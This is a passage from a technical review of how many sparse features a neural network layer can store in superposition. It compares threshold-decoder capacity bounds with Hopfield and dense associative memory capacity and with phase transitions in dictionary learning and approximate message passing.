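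Better results are possible for particular inputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with six active features in which a threshold of 6/7 identifies exactly those six. An inactive feature never passes this threshold because its six overlaps with the active features add up to at most 6/7. An active feature passes if at least three of its five overlaps with the other active features are positive, which is true of all six in this example.

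Opposed pairs would have the lowest loss for 50 very rare features in 25 dimensions, but they do worse on this test. The two features in a pair cancel when both are active at strength 1, so opposed pairs can handle only one active feature, compared with three for the equiangular frame.

### What the constants do

At m = 4,096 and n = 100,000, the inverse of the Welch value is 65.35, so the condition (2k − 1)μ < 1 would allow 33 active features. This figure is only illustrative, because no real equiangular tight frame of this size exists. Such a frame requires 1/μ to be an odd integer unless n is m + 1 or 2m.

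The worst-case guarantee covers up to 33 active features, more than the average of 20 covered by the random-input guarantee, although random inputs are the easier problem. If an average of 20 features are active, only about 0.3% of inputs have more than 33 active. The worst-case result alone would therefore cover an average of almost 22 active features at a failure probability of 0.01. With n fixed at 100,000, the random-input formula gives a higher limit than the worst-case formula only above about 8,500 dimensions, even though m/log n eventually grows much faster than √m.

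The value of m/log n here is 356, about 18 times the guaranteed number. Part of this factor is real and part comes from the proof. Li and colleagues found the exact leading constants for random Gaussian feature vectors with exactly k active features of strength 1. With a threshold of 1/2, the required width is about 8k log n, which allows 44 active features. With the best threshold, it is

k (√(2 log k) + √(2 log n))²,

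which allows 69. The best threshold is above 1/2, because there are far more inactive readouts that could cross it by chance.

These constants are exact only in the limit of large k and n/k. The exact law for Gaussian readouts gives 37 active features with a threshold of 1/2 and 49 with the best threshold, if the failure probability must stay below 0.01. So the Bernstein bound underestimates how many active features even random vectors can support. It also gives no guarantee for random vectors of this size, because their coherence (largest overlap) is about 0.1 and the formula requires it to be below 0.045.

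For worst-case inputs and Gaussian vectors, the theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues gives an even wider range. With probability at least 90%, the number of active features that W can handle is between 3 and 215.

| Decoder and inputs | Width needed | Features allowed | Active features at m = 4,096, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps at most μ, no sums | at most 4 log(n)/μ² | at least e^(mμ²/4) | not applicable |
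| Sparse optimisation, all inputs | order k log(n/k) | k e^(cm/k) | about 365 for typical non-negative inputs |
| One linear readout with error below ε, all inputs | at most 4k² log(n)/ε²; at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k) | at least e^(mε²/(4k²)) | at least 4 for ε = 1/2 |
| Threshold of 1/2, random inputs, Gaussian vectors | 8k log n | e^(m/(8k)) | 44 (37 with 1% failures) |
| Best threshold, random inputs, Gaussian vectors | k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log n))² | exp[(√(m/k) − √(2 log k))²/2] | 69 (49 with 1% failures) |
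| Threshold, all inputs, equiangular tight frame | about 4k² for n much larger than m | at most m(m + 1)/2 | 33 if the frame existed |

In the second row, c is a constant that depends on W and on whether all inputs or only typical ones have to work.

The critical width m*, at which trained networks begin to represent every feature, is based on another criterion. A feature only has to lower the average squared error to be assigned a vector, so at this size m* corresponds to several hundred active features.

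### The number of features for a given sparsity

The third column of the table gives n for a fixed width. Because n appears only inside logarithms in most of the width formulas, it is extremely sensitive to k. These are the first-order values for 4,096 dimensions:

| Active features | Basis pursuit, typical inputs | Best threshold, random inputs | Threshold of 1/2, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
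| 20 | 6 × 10^45 | 4 × 10^30 | 10^11 |
| 50 | 3 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^8 | 28,000 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^10 | fewer than 4,096 | fewer than 4,096 |

With 20 active features, the number of available directions doesn't limit any of these decoders in practice. With 100, a threshold decoder makes errors if there are more features than dimensions, while basis pursuit still handles tens of billions of features. A claim that a layer can hold exponentially many features therefore means little unless we know how many are active at once.

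### Power activations

With a different activation function, the number of features a layer can hold can grow as a power of its width instead of exponentially. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner bounded the gain (the reduction in loss relative to an all-zero output) for bias-free networks with the activation t^q, where q is odd.

A short calculation suggests why the capacity should be about m^q. Two features overlap by about 1/√m, so an active feature adds an error of about m^(−q/2) to each other feature's output. The squared errors on all n outputs add up to about n/m^q, which is small compared with the signal only while n is below m^q.

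The proof of the upper bound makes this idea exact. The output (w_i · h)^q is a linear function of the m^q products of q coordinates of h, so the network is a special case of a linear readout from m^q numbers. Each of these numbers can contribute at most order p to the gain.

For n > m^q and sufficiently large m, the best gain lies between

min(p m^q, m p^(1/q)) and min(p m^q, m),

up to constants that depend on q and the distribution of strengths. The upper limit of order m requires an additional assumption, which Gaussian strengths satisfy. It holds for any activation function, because it bounds how much the m hidden numbers can reveal about the input.

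The two bounds agree when p is at most m^(−q). In that range, on average at most one of the m^q stored features is active. A cubic network can therefore hold about m³ features, but only if they are so rare that two are seldom active together.

For larger p, the construction behind the lower bound stores only about m p^(1/q − 1) features. With q = 3 and m = 100, the upper and lower bounds match up to p = 10^(−6). At p = 10^(−4), ignoring constants, the lower bound is about 5 and the upper bound about 100, compared with 0.01 for a network without overlap. Superposition clearly helps, but the gain is uncertain by a factor of about 20.

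Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also optimised cubic networks numerically, with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 dimensions. The gain was proportional to p for very rare features, as they had proved, but the results at larger p didn't show which bound is closer to the truth. They expect the upper bound, of order m, to be the loose one.

### Computing with stored features

A network usually has to combine features as well as read them. Li and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be to compute the AND of every pair of features, again with random Gaussian feature vectors and exactly k active features. The unit for features i and j adds their two readouts and applies a threshold. Without interference, the sum would equal the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2), so a natural threshold is 3/2.

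They compared two standards of success. Under one, the expected number of wrong outputs has to go to zero. Under the other, the probability that every output is correct has to go to one. When log k is much smaller than log n, the required widths are:

| Standard | Threshold of 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors goes to zero | 16k log n | 4k log n |
| No errors, with probability going to one | 8k log n | 2k log n |

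The expected number of errors needs twice the width because the units share readouts. The critical pairs have one active and one inactive feature, and there are about kn of them. Let σ = √(k/m) be the size of the interference in one readout. If all these pairs had independent interference, the largest sum would be about 2σ√(log k + log n). But the sums come from only k active and n − k inactive readouts, so the largest is about

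σ (√(2 log k) + √(2 log n)).

For small log k, this is smaller by a factor of √2, and the required width depends on its square.

The expected number of errors doesn't reflect this sharing, because it is the sum of the individual error probabilities whether or not the errors occur together. On rare inputs, one active readout is unusually large and causes errors in a huge number of pairs at once. These inputs dominate the average even if almost every input has no errors. Physicists call this kind of average "annealed" and use "quenched" for the behaviour of a typical sample.

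In one simulation by Li and colleagues, with 1,024 active features and n = 1,024^64, all 4,096 random draws gave correct outputs for every pair, even though the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10^19.

The distinction between the two error standards matters less at realistic sizes. For m = 4,096 and n = 100,000, the full first-order formulas with a threshold of 3/2 allow 18 active features under the expected-error standard and 20 under the no-error standard. With the best thresholds, they allow 25 and 26. The choice of threshold matters more, as it did in another simulation with 1,024 active features and n = 1,024^4. At one width in that simulation, the network was entirely correct on 3,984 of 4,096 draws with a well-chosen threshold, but on only 2 with a threshold of 3/2.

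Computing AND directly also supports fewer active features (26) than reading single features does (69), because each unit adds two noisy readouts before applying a threshold. A network could avoid this by first rounding every readout to 0 or 1, but it would need an intermediate layer with one unit for each of the n features.

Storing the results requires even more width. If 20 features are active, so are 190 of the roughly 5 billion pairs. Li and colleagues derive the width needed to store such outputs in superposition and read them back, and their formula gives about 19,000 dimensions here. The required width grows quadratically with the number of active inputs.

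A network that computes only some of the pairs can be much smaller, but its number of weights then limits how many outputs it can compute. Shi and colleagues report Adler and Shavit's result that, for certain families of Boolean functions, a layer of width m can compute at most about m²/log m outputs, although storing that many takes only logarithmic width. Known constructions come fairly close to this bound. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Hänni and colleagues built networks that emulate sparse circuits of width about m^(3/2), and Adler and Shavit reached nearly m² by applying a threshold after every stage to stop errors from building up.

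## What does the capacity of associative memories say about feature capacity?

Physicists calculated how many overlapping patterns an associative memory can hold long before interpretability researchers asked a similar question about features. An associative memory is a network that recovers a complete stored pattern from a damaged copy. Hopfield (1982) described the best-known one in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*.

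### Signal and noise in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network has N neurons, and the state s_i of each neuron is +1 or −1. Neuron i adds up its inputs, Σ_j J_ij s_j, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. The neurons update one at a time until nothing changes. To store P random patterns ξ^1, …, ξ^P, Hopfield used the Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between neurons that have the same state:

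J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ, with J_ii = 0.

When the network is in the first pattern, the total input to neuron i is ξ_i^1 plus crosstalk from the other P − 1 patterns. The crosstalk is a sum of about PN random terms of size 1/N, so it is roughly Gaussian with variance α = P/N. The neuron flips if the crosstalk has the opposite sign to ξ_i^1 and a magnitude greater than 1, which has probability 0.0008 at α = 0.1.

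Hopfield's own calculation used states 0 and 1, for which the noise variance relative to the signal is twice as large as for states −1 and 1. With 10 patterns and 100 neurons, the calculation gives each neuron a 0.9% chance of being wrong and each pattern a 40% chance of having no errors. In simulations, 60% of patterns had no errors. Hopfield found that recall became poor at about 0.15N patterns, where N is the number of neurons.

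If all N neurons must be correct, capacity grows more slowly than N. N e^(−1/(2α)) must then be small, which requires P < N/(2 ln N), or at most 246 patterns for 4,096 neurons. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, showed that the two estimates are compatible, because a network that tolerates a small fraction of wrong neurons can store a number of patterns proportional to N. The calculation above is not enough to show this because it ignores how wrong neurons affect the rest of the network.

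### The replica method

The calculation starts by assigning each state an energy, −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j, which the updates never increase. A state has probability proportional to e^(−β × energy), where β is the inverse temperature. At high β, only low-energy states have significant probability. The partition function Z is the sum of these exponentials over all states, and ln Z determines averages such as the network's overlap with a stored pattern.

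Z depends on the random patterns, and its average can be misleading. For example, a product of 100 random factors, each either 0.5 or 1.5, has an average of 1, but its typical value is about 6 × 10^(−7). Averaging the logarithm gives the typical value. The replica method does this with the identity

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim_{c→0} (⟨Z^c⟩ − 1)/c.

If c is a whole number, Z^c is the partition function of c copies, or replicas, of the network, all with the same stored patterns. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, divide the calculation into four steps:

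1. Average Z^c over the patterns. The copies don't interact before this step, but averaging couples them.
2. Rewrite the result in terms of a few order parameters, such as the overlap between two copies.
3. Find the values of the order parameters that dominate when N is large.
4. Assume a form for the relations between copies, and let c go to zero.

The simplest assumption in the last step is replica symmetry, which means that every pair of copies has the same overlap. The method is not rigorous because it extends a formula for whole numbers of copies down to zero, and because the assumed form can be wrong.

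For the Hopfield network at zero temperature, Amit and colleagues obtained

M = erf( M/√(2αR) ), R = 1/(1 − C)², C = √(2/(παR)) exp(−M²/(2αR)).

M is the overlap with the retrieved pattern and equals 1 for perfect recall. The first equation is the signal-to-noise calculation again, with signal M and noise variance αR. The factor R exceeds 1 because the other patterns determine which neurons are in the wrong state, and these errors increase the crosstalk.

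At α ≈ 0.138, R is about 1.5 and the overlap M is 0.967, so about 1.5% of neurons are wrong. Above this value, the only solution is M = 0, and this sudden drop in overlap is a first-order transition.

The network has three regimes at zero temperature. Below α ≈ 0.051, the states close to stored patterns have the lowest energy. Between 0.051 and 0.138, they are still stable, but spin-glass states, which resemble no single pattern, have lower energy. Above 0.138, only the spin-glass states remain.

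Replica symmetry can't be exactly right here, because it gives the retrieval states an entropy of −0.0014 per neuron at the limit, and entropy, as the logarithm of a number of states, can't be negative. Steffan and Kühn (1994), in *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models*, found that correcting for this raises the capacity only slightly, and they could not confirm an earlier corrected value of 0.144.

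### Gardner's limit for the best connections

Elizabeth Gardner reversed the problem by fixing the patterns and asking which connections would make all of them stable. For a single neuron, the sets of N incoming weights with a fixed sum of squares form a sphere. Each pattern requires the neuron's total input to have a particular sign, which rules out half of the sphere. The Gardner volume is the part of the sphere that satisfies every requirement, and the replica method gives the typical value of its logarithm. Mézard (1989) notes in *The space of interactions in neural networks* that this region is convex and that the capacity is 2N patterns.

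Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem gives the same limit without the replica method. The probability that N weights can satisfy P random sign requirements equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 fair coin tosses. This probability is one half at P = 2N, and for large N it drops sharply from one to zero as P passes 2N.

The Hebbian rule therefore reaches only about 7% of the capacity that the best connections allow. Other learning rules come much closer. In *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reached 1.59 patterns per neuron by training each neuron so that its recurrent input carries the same information as its external input. Lucibello and Malatesta show that the limit falls to 0.833 if every weight has to be +1 or −1.

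### Sparse patterns

Let each neuron now be 0 or 1, with a fraction f of the neurons active in each pattern. The original Hebbian rule fails because all patterns share the same large average. In *Information storage in neural networks with low levels of activity*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky show that it can then store fewer than 1 + 1/a² patterns, where a = 2f − 1. At f = 0.01, that is about two patterns. Subtracting the average activity solves the problem:

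J_ij = [1/(N f(1 − f))] Σ_μ (η_i^μ − f)(η_j^μ − f),

where η_i^μ is the state of neuron i in pattern μ. Tsodyks and Feigelman calculated the capacity of this rule in 1988.

When the network is in a stored pattern, the average inputs to active and inactive neurons differ by 1. Most of the noise on neuron i comes from the patterns in which it is active, a fraction f of the total, and each contributes a variance of about 1/N. The noise variance is therefore αf. Let the threshold be a distance θ above the average input of inactive neurons. Since inactive neurons outnumber active ones by about 1/f to 1, the false-activation probability, roughly e^(−θ²/(2αf)), has to be below f. With θ close to 1, the capacity is

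α ≈ 1/(2f |ln f|).

Gardner's limit has the same leading form. For patterns with active fraction f, it is the largest α for which some threshold t satisfies

1/α = f A(t) + (1 − f) B(t).

Here z is a standard Gaussian variable, A(t) is the average of (t − z)² counting only values of z below t, and B(t) is the same average counting only values above t. At f = 1/2 the best threshold is t = 0 and α is 2. For small f, the best t² is approximately 2|ln f|, so the first term dominates and 1/α is about 2f|ln f|. Gardner (1987) showed that optimal capacity increases as the patterns become more biased.

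A network can store more patterns when they are sparse, but each pattern contains less information. A pattern has N H(f) bits, where H(f) is the entropy of a single neuron, approximately f log₂(1/f). The network has about N² connections, so it stores at most αH(f) bits per connection. As f goes to zero, this approaches 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, even though α grows without limit.

At f = 0.01, the leading formula is still inaccurate:

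| Calculation at f = 0.01 | Patterns per neuron | Bits per connection, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Leading formula, 1/(2f\|ln f\|) | 10.9 | 0.88 |
| Hebbian rule with finite-f correction | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| Gardner's limit from the full equation | 19.2 | 1.55 |

The correction comes from *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (Feng and Brunel, 2021), which found that the best threshold approaches 1 very slowly. The threshold is only 0.61 at f = 0.01, and the capacity is proportional to its square. The paper reports that the Hebbian rule reaches around a third of the upper bound at this f, but the values in the table put it closer to a fifth.

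An older associative memory stores almost as much information with on/off connections. In the network that David Willshaw and colleagues proposed in 1969, an input pattern retrieves an output pattern, each with k active neurons out of N. A connection is on if the neurons at both ends are active in at least one stored pair. An output neuron fires only if its connections from all k active inputs are on.

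With N neurons in each layer and k active neurons per pattern, the network stores the most information when half of its connections are on. A neuron that should be silent then fires with probability 2^(−k), so k = log₂ N keeps the expected number of such errors per pattern near one. After the network stores P pairs, the fraction of connections still off is e^(−Pk²/N²), which is one half at P = (ln 2)N²/k². Each output pattern contains about k log₂ N = k² bits, so the total is (ln 2)N², or 0.69 bits per connection. With N = 4,096 and k = 12, the network stores about 81,000 pairs.

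### Matching features to patterns or to neurons

Hopfield networks and toy models both use a matrix of summed products and a threshold, but there are two ways to match their parts:

| Hopfield network | Features as patterns | Features as neurons |
|---|---|---|
| P patterns | n features | m dimensions |
| N neurons | m dimensions | n features |
| Connection matrix J, before removing its diagonal | WW^T | (m/n) W^T W |
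| Load α = P/N | n/m | m/n |

If features are patterns, each feature vector w_i is a stored pattern divided by √N, and the hidden vector h is the state of the network. The Hebbian limit then allows only 0.138 features per dimension, or 565 in 4,096 dimensions. The negative of a stored pattern is also stable, which doubles the count to 1,130, still fewer than the number of dimensions. Sparse patterns do allow superposition, with a corrected capacity of about 16,500 patterns at f = 0.01. However, f here is the fraction of hidden neurons that each feature uses, not how often the feature is active.

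The limit for dense patterns is low because the network has to restore every coordinate of the hidden vector separately, and all P patterns contribute crosstalk to each coordinate. A toy model's readout, w_i · h, combines all m coordinates to recover a single number.

If features are neurons, one update of all the neurons looks like a forward pass of the toy model, since both multiply by a low-rank Gram matrix and apply a threshold. But the load is now m/n, so the Hebbian limit would cap the width, which makes no sense for a toy model, where extra width reduces interference.

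The mismatch arises because the Hopfield network has to preserve the rows of W, while the toy model has to preserve sparse inputs. Each new row is therefore another state for the Hopfield network to store, but it helps the toy model separate its inputs. The Hopfield network also removes the diagonal of the matrix, which carries all of the signal in the toy model. If features are independent, the other features contain no information about feature i, so a network without a diagonal couldn't reconstruct it.

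Even so, the formula for sparse memories reappears in the toy model. When all active features have strength 1, the approximation of Guo and colleagues gives a leading critical width of 2E ln(n/E). The number of features per dimension at that width is

n/m = 1/(2p |ln p|),

which is the Tsodyks–Feigelman capacity with p in place of f.

The two calculations use the same arithmetic. The noise variance is proportional to fP/N in the memory and to pn/m in the toy model, and in both the threshold has to keep false activations about as rare as true ones. But features correspond to patterns in the noise calculation and to neurons in the threshold calculation. The shared arithmetic therefore doesn't make the two systems equivalent, and results about one may not hold for the other.

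Li and colleagues point out a narrower parallel. The choice of error criterion changes the capacity constants of both associative memories and gates that read features in superposition.

### Retrieving one pattern or reconstructing a sum

The sudden collapse at 0.138 depends on recurrence. At α = 0.2, above the limit, a network that starts in a stored pattern and updates all its neurons once still has 98.7% of them right. Only repeated updates destroy the pattern. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) notes that capacity limits in general come from analysing stable states and give little information about how a network reaches them. A toy model makes only one pass, so its errors cannot feed back.

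A larger difference is that a Hopfield network is designed to retrieve a single pattern. Hopfield considered an input made of 60% of one stimulus and 40% of another. A linear memory would return a mixture of the two associated outputs, whereas Hopfield's network would most likely return only the first. A toy model should return the mixture, because it has to recover every active feature.

Hopfield networks do have some stable mixtures. Amit and colleagues found that states with equal overlap with three patterns become stable below a load of α ≈ 0.03, and that larger mixtures require a lower load. These states are errors in a memory. Each neuron keeps only the sign of the sum, so the states lose the strengths that a toy model tries to reconstruct.

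The two fields also optimise different things. Gardner optimises the connections for fixed random patterns, whereas training a toy model changes the feature vectors, which determine the connections. Gardner's limit is therefore not an upper bound on the number of features a toy model can represent, and the difference between 0.138 and 2 doesn't measure how much training improves on random feature vectors.

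### Dense associative memories

Some later memories resemble the toy model's decoder more closely. With features as patterns, and ignoring the removed diagonal, the Hopfield update is sign(WW^T s). It computes the overlap of the state with every pattern, then adds up the patterns in proportion to those overlaps. The many small overlaps cause the crosstalk. Dense associative memories, which Krotov and Hopfield connected to modern deep learning in 2016, suppress them first:

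s' = sign( W F(W^T s) ),

where F is a steep function that acts on each overlap separately. The expression W^T s followed by a nonlinearity is a toy-model decoder, and multiplying by W encodes the result again.

With F(t) = t^q, the network can store up to order N^q patterns. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* gives this power law for neurons that interact in groups of q + 1. The network can store this many patterns because raising overlaps to the power q shrinks small ones much more than large ones, which also explains the m^q features in Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's autoencoders.

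An exponential F allows exponentially many patterns. If F(t) = e^(βNt), the correct pattern has weight e^(βN), while the weights of the others add up to P(cosh β)^N on average. The correct pattern therefore dominates, starting from a clean copy, as long as P is well below

e^(N(β − ln cosh β)).

At β = 1 the exponent is 0.57N. Lucibello and Mézard derived sharp asymptotics for exponential memories in 2024.

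These capacities, like the count of nearly perpendicular directions, apply to one pattern at a time. When a state contains several patterns, there is crosstalk between them, and a steep F amplifies the strongest pattern relative to the rest. *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity* (2025) adds that most capacity analyses assume nearly ideally separated patterns with independent variables, which are rare in real data.

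### Patterns that are sums of features

In *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) changed the patterns stored in a Hopfield network so that each was built from a sum of features. They drew D random features, each a list of N values of ±1. To make a pattern, they multiplied each feature by a random Gaussian coefficient, added the results, and took the sign of each coordinate. They then stored P such patterns with the usual Hebbian rule.

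The replica method gives three phases. When P/N is small, the stored patterns are stable. At higher loads, the network enters a spin-glass phase and the patterns are no longer stable. If D/N is below about 0.138, storing even more patterns makes the features stable, although they were never stored directly.

The number 0.138 appears again because, when P is very large, averaging over patterns makes the connection matrix proportional to a Hebbian matrix of the features. The network then behaves like an ordinary Hopfield network with D stored patterns. In simulations at D/N = 0.03, the features became stable close to the predicted value of P/N.

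The follow-up paper *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024) found that mixtures of features can also become stable beyond this transition. Some of these mixtures correspond to stored examples and others to unseen ones. This is closer to what a toy model does, because the network preserves combinations of features as well as single features. But every feature contributes to every pattern, so the data aren't sparse, and the limit of 0.138N means the network has fewer features than neurons.

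### Linking one set of vectors to another

Factual recall is a memory problem in which the vectors are in superposition. The task is to link each of P input vectors, representing cities for example, to one of P output vectors, representing countries, in m dimensions. A matrix A maps the input vector e to Ae, and the correct output must have a larger inner product with Ae than any other output. Cabannes and colleagues introduced this setting and studied its scaling laws with a fixed number of possible outputs.

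Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated the capacity with as many outputs as inputs. All inputs compete for the same outputs, which makes the constraints hard to analyse together. They therefore gave each input its own independent set of competing outputs and applied the replica method. The largest number of associations satisfies

P ln P = m²/2.

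Barnfield and colleagues later proved the same limit for the original problem with shared outputs. At m = 4,096 the formula gives about 630,000 associations, or 150 input vectors per dimension. But convergence to the limit is slow, and the trained networks, which were much smaller, stored more than the formula predicts.

This limit has the same form as Gardner's limit for sparse patterns. Here the matrix needs m²/P = 2 ln P weights per association. In a sparse memory, a neuron needs 2|ln f| incoming weights for each pattern in which it must be active. In both cases the logarithm appears because the correct value has to stay above the largest of many random competing values.

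Optimising the matrix matters most when every association has to be right. With Hebbian weights, the scores of the correct outputs fluctuate as much as those of the wrong ones. The lowest of the P correct scores must exceed the wrong scores for the same input, and a rough Gaussian estimate puts the limit at P ln P = m²/8, a quarter of the optimum. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the optimal matrix instead raises the correct scores just above the typical value of the highest wrong score.

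They also restricted the rank of A, as a narrow hidden layer between the input and output would. The value of P ln P/m² at capacity falls from 0.50 at full rank to 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at quarter rank. A network with half as many hidden dimensions can therefore still store more than 90% as many associations. But each query contains a single input vector, so these values don't determine how many associations the network could recall at once from a sum of several inputs.

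## When can the feature directions be learned from data?

In the networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained, gradient descent chose W for features that the experimenters already knew. An interpretability researcher has the reverse problem. The researcher can record a language model's hidden vectors, but knows neither the feature vectors nor which features are active. If the hidden vectors are sparse sums of feature vectors, as in the toy model, then N recorded vectors form the columns of a matrix

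Y = WX,

where each column of X holds the feature strengths for one sample. Recovering W and X from Y is called dictionary learning, and sparse autoencoders are one method for it.

Some ambiguities are harmless, such as renumbering the features, or doubling a feature vector and halving its strengths. But Y also stays the same if we replace W with WU⁻¹ and X with UX, for any invertible n-by-n matrix U. Sparsity has to rule out these alternatives, and it can rule out most of them because most choices of U turn a sparse X into a dense one.

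The covariance of the hidden vectors is not enough to recover the feature directions. For independent features with equal variance, it is proportional to WW^T. When the features form a tight frame, as they nearly do in large toy models with identical features, WW^T is proportional to the identity. The hidden vectors then have the same variance in every direction, so principal component analysis can't find any of the features.

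### Counting equations and unknowns

Y contains mN known numbers. The unknowns are the mn entries of W and about EN non-zero strengths. Exact recovery therefore requires mN to be at least mn + EN, or

N ≥ n × m/(m − E).

With 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and 50 active features on average, this is 10,526 samples, barely more than one per feature. Each feature is active in about 53 of them. If E is m or more, no number of samples is enough. The count ignores the information needed to identify which features are active, because that is a finite number of bits, whereas each strength, measured without noise, has unlimited digits.

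Early proofs required far more data than the counting bound. *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima, 2013) cites a guarantee by Aharon and colleagues for inputs with k active features, which needs more than k + 1 samples for every possible set of k features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and k = 5, that is about 450 million samples, compared with a counting bound of 112. *Phase Diagram and Approximate Message Passing for Blind Calibration and Dictionary Learning* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2013) reports that later guarantees needed on the order of n log n samples or a higher power of n, depending on the assumptions.

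### Known feature vectors

The problem is easier to understand if W is known and only the strengths are unknown, a case called compressed sensing. In 2010, Ganguli and Sompolinsky used the replica method to analyse basis pursuit. In 2012, Krzakala, Mézard and others analysed estimation when the distribution of strengths is known.

Approximate message passing (AMP) is an algorithm for this task whose behaviour in large systems is simple to predict. Let W have random Gaussian entries with variance 1/m, and let active strengths be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. AMP starts by estimating every strength as zero and computes the toy model's readouts, w_i · h. Each readout is the true strength plus interference with variance E/m. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

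1. Replace each readout by the average strength of a feature with that readout, using the known p and distribution of strengths.
2. Subtract from h the part that these estimates explain.
3. Take the inner product of the remainder with each feature vector and add the current estimate, which gives a new readout with less interference.

The estimates already depend on W, so using W again would distort the noise. AMP adds a correction to the remainder that keeps the noise Gaussian from one round to the next.

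As a result, a single number describes the state of the algorithm. If τ² is the variance of the interference, then after each round

new τ² = (n/m) × mmse(τ²),

where mmse(τ²) is the smallest possible mean squared error when estimating one strength from a readout with Gaussian noise of variance τ². This recursion is called state evolution.

When m/n = 0.5 and p = 0.2, E/m is 0.4. The squared error per feature starts at 0.2. Evaluating the recursion numerically gives 0.106, 0.068 and 0.047 after the first three rounds, and the error continues towards zero. Basis pursuit narrowly fails here because, at this width, it works only up to p ≈ 0.193 when strengths can have either sign.

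When the error is already small, mmse(τ²) is close to pτ², so each round multiplies the error by about E/m. Perfect recovery is therefore a stable solution whenever m is larger than E. But the recursion can also have a second stable solution with a larger error, and AMP, which starts with no information, reaches that one first. At m/n = 0.5 this happens once p exceeds 0.317, according to Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2014), in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization*. Compressed sensing at this width thus has three phases:

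- easy, for p below 0.317, where AMP recovers the strengths;
- hard, for p between 0.317 and 0.5, where h determines the strengths but AMP stops at a larger error;
- impossible, for p above 0.5, where h doesn't contain enough information.

For a known random W, mathematicians have proved that state evolution describes AMP correctly. The label "hard" has weaker support. Kabashima and colleagues expect a large class of other algorithms to fail in this phase too, but they base this on experience with similar problems, not on a proof.

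### Unknown feature vectors

Sakata and Kabashima, and Krzakala and colleagues, extended this analysis to an unknown W. They assume a learner that knows p and the distributions of the strengths and of the entries of W. The learner estimates the strengths by averaging over all pairs of W and X that could have produced Y, weighting each pair by its probability. This estimate is called Bayes-optimal because no other has a smaller squared error on average.

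The theory needs two order parameters. Q_W is the overlap between the estimated and true feature vectors and runs from 0 to 1. Q_x is the corresponding overlap for the strengths and runs from 0 to p. The part of the data that the estimates leave unexplained is

R = p − Q_W Q_x,

in units where each coordinate of the hidden vector has variance p. Let γ = N/n be the number of samples per feature. State evolution without measurement noise then becomes

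- τ² = (n/m) R/Q_W;
- Q_x = p − mmse(τ²);
- Q_W = γQ_x/(γQ_x + R).

The first equation gives the interference when the feature vectors are only partly correct. The third equation gives the accuracy of feature vectors learned from partly correct strengths. Setting Q_W = 1 recovers the recursion for a known W.

Sakata and Kabashima solved these equations at the same point, m/n = 0.5 and p = 0.2:

| Samples per feature | Samples for n = 10,000 | Phase | AMP without prior knowledge of W |
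|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.67 | below 16,667 | impossible | no exact recovery |
| 1.67 to 2 | 16,667 to 20,000 | hard | stays at zero overlap |
| 2 to 3.84 | 20,000 to 38,410 | hard | stops at partly correct feature vectors |
| above 3.84 | above 38,410 | easy | recovers W and X |

The first threshold is the counting bound. To explain why it should be sufficient, they compare the free entropy of the solutions, which is the logarithm of their total probability weight. Add measurement noise with a tiny variance Δ. The free entropy of the correct solution, divided by n², then contains the term

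½ [γ(m/n − p) − m/n] ln(1/Δ).

The bracket is the number of equations minus the number of unknowns, divided by n². If it is positive, the term grows without limit as the noise vanishes, while the free entropy of the other solutions stays finite, so the correct solution dominates. By this argument, the required number of samples is proportional to n whenever m/n and p are fixed and m exceeds E.

The threshold of 2 comes from AMP's starting point. When both overlaps are close to zero, one round multiplies them by γm/n, so they grow only if

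N > n²/m.

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is 100,000 samples, nearly ten times the counting bound. The extra samples needed for an efficient algorithm therefore increase with the number of features per dimension. Noise with s times the variance of the signal multiplies the required number of samples by (1 + s)², so noise as strong as the signal quadruples it.

Even with more than n²/m samples, AMP can stop at partly correct feature vectors. This is no longer a problem for very small p, where Kabashima and colleagues find that the easy phase at m/n = 0.5 begins at 2 samples per feature, compared with a counting bound of 1. As p rises to 0.317, the number of samples AMP needs goes to infinity, because above that value it can't recover the strengths even when given W.

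A rough initial estimate of W makes the computation easier but doesn't reduce the amount of information required. In the theory of Krzakala and colleagues, a more accurate initial estimate lowers AMP's threshold towards the counting bound but doesn't change the bound. When they ran AMP from an initial W with an error of about 10%, the results agreed well with the predictions for small numbers of samples. With more samples, the results deviated because the systems were small, and the deviations grew with the initial error. They therefore couldn't solve the full dictionary learning problem with their algorithm. Their tests didn't reach the very large systems for which they predicted an easy phase with unknown W.

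Measurement noise also makes the phases less distinct. With weak noise, the error above the threshold is proportional to the noise variance instead of zero. At m/n = 0.5 and p = 0.2, noise with 5% of the signal's variance is enough to remove the jump in the error, and AMP is then predicted to be optimal for any number of samples.

### The missing correlations

Kabashima and colleagues derived the formulas twice, once with the replica method and once by analyzing AMP. They called the results conjectures but expected them to be exact, partly because the two derivations agreed. However, both derivations rely on the same approximation.

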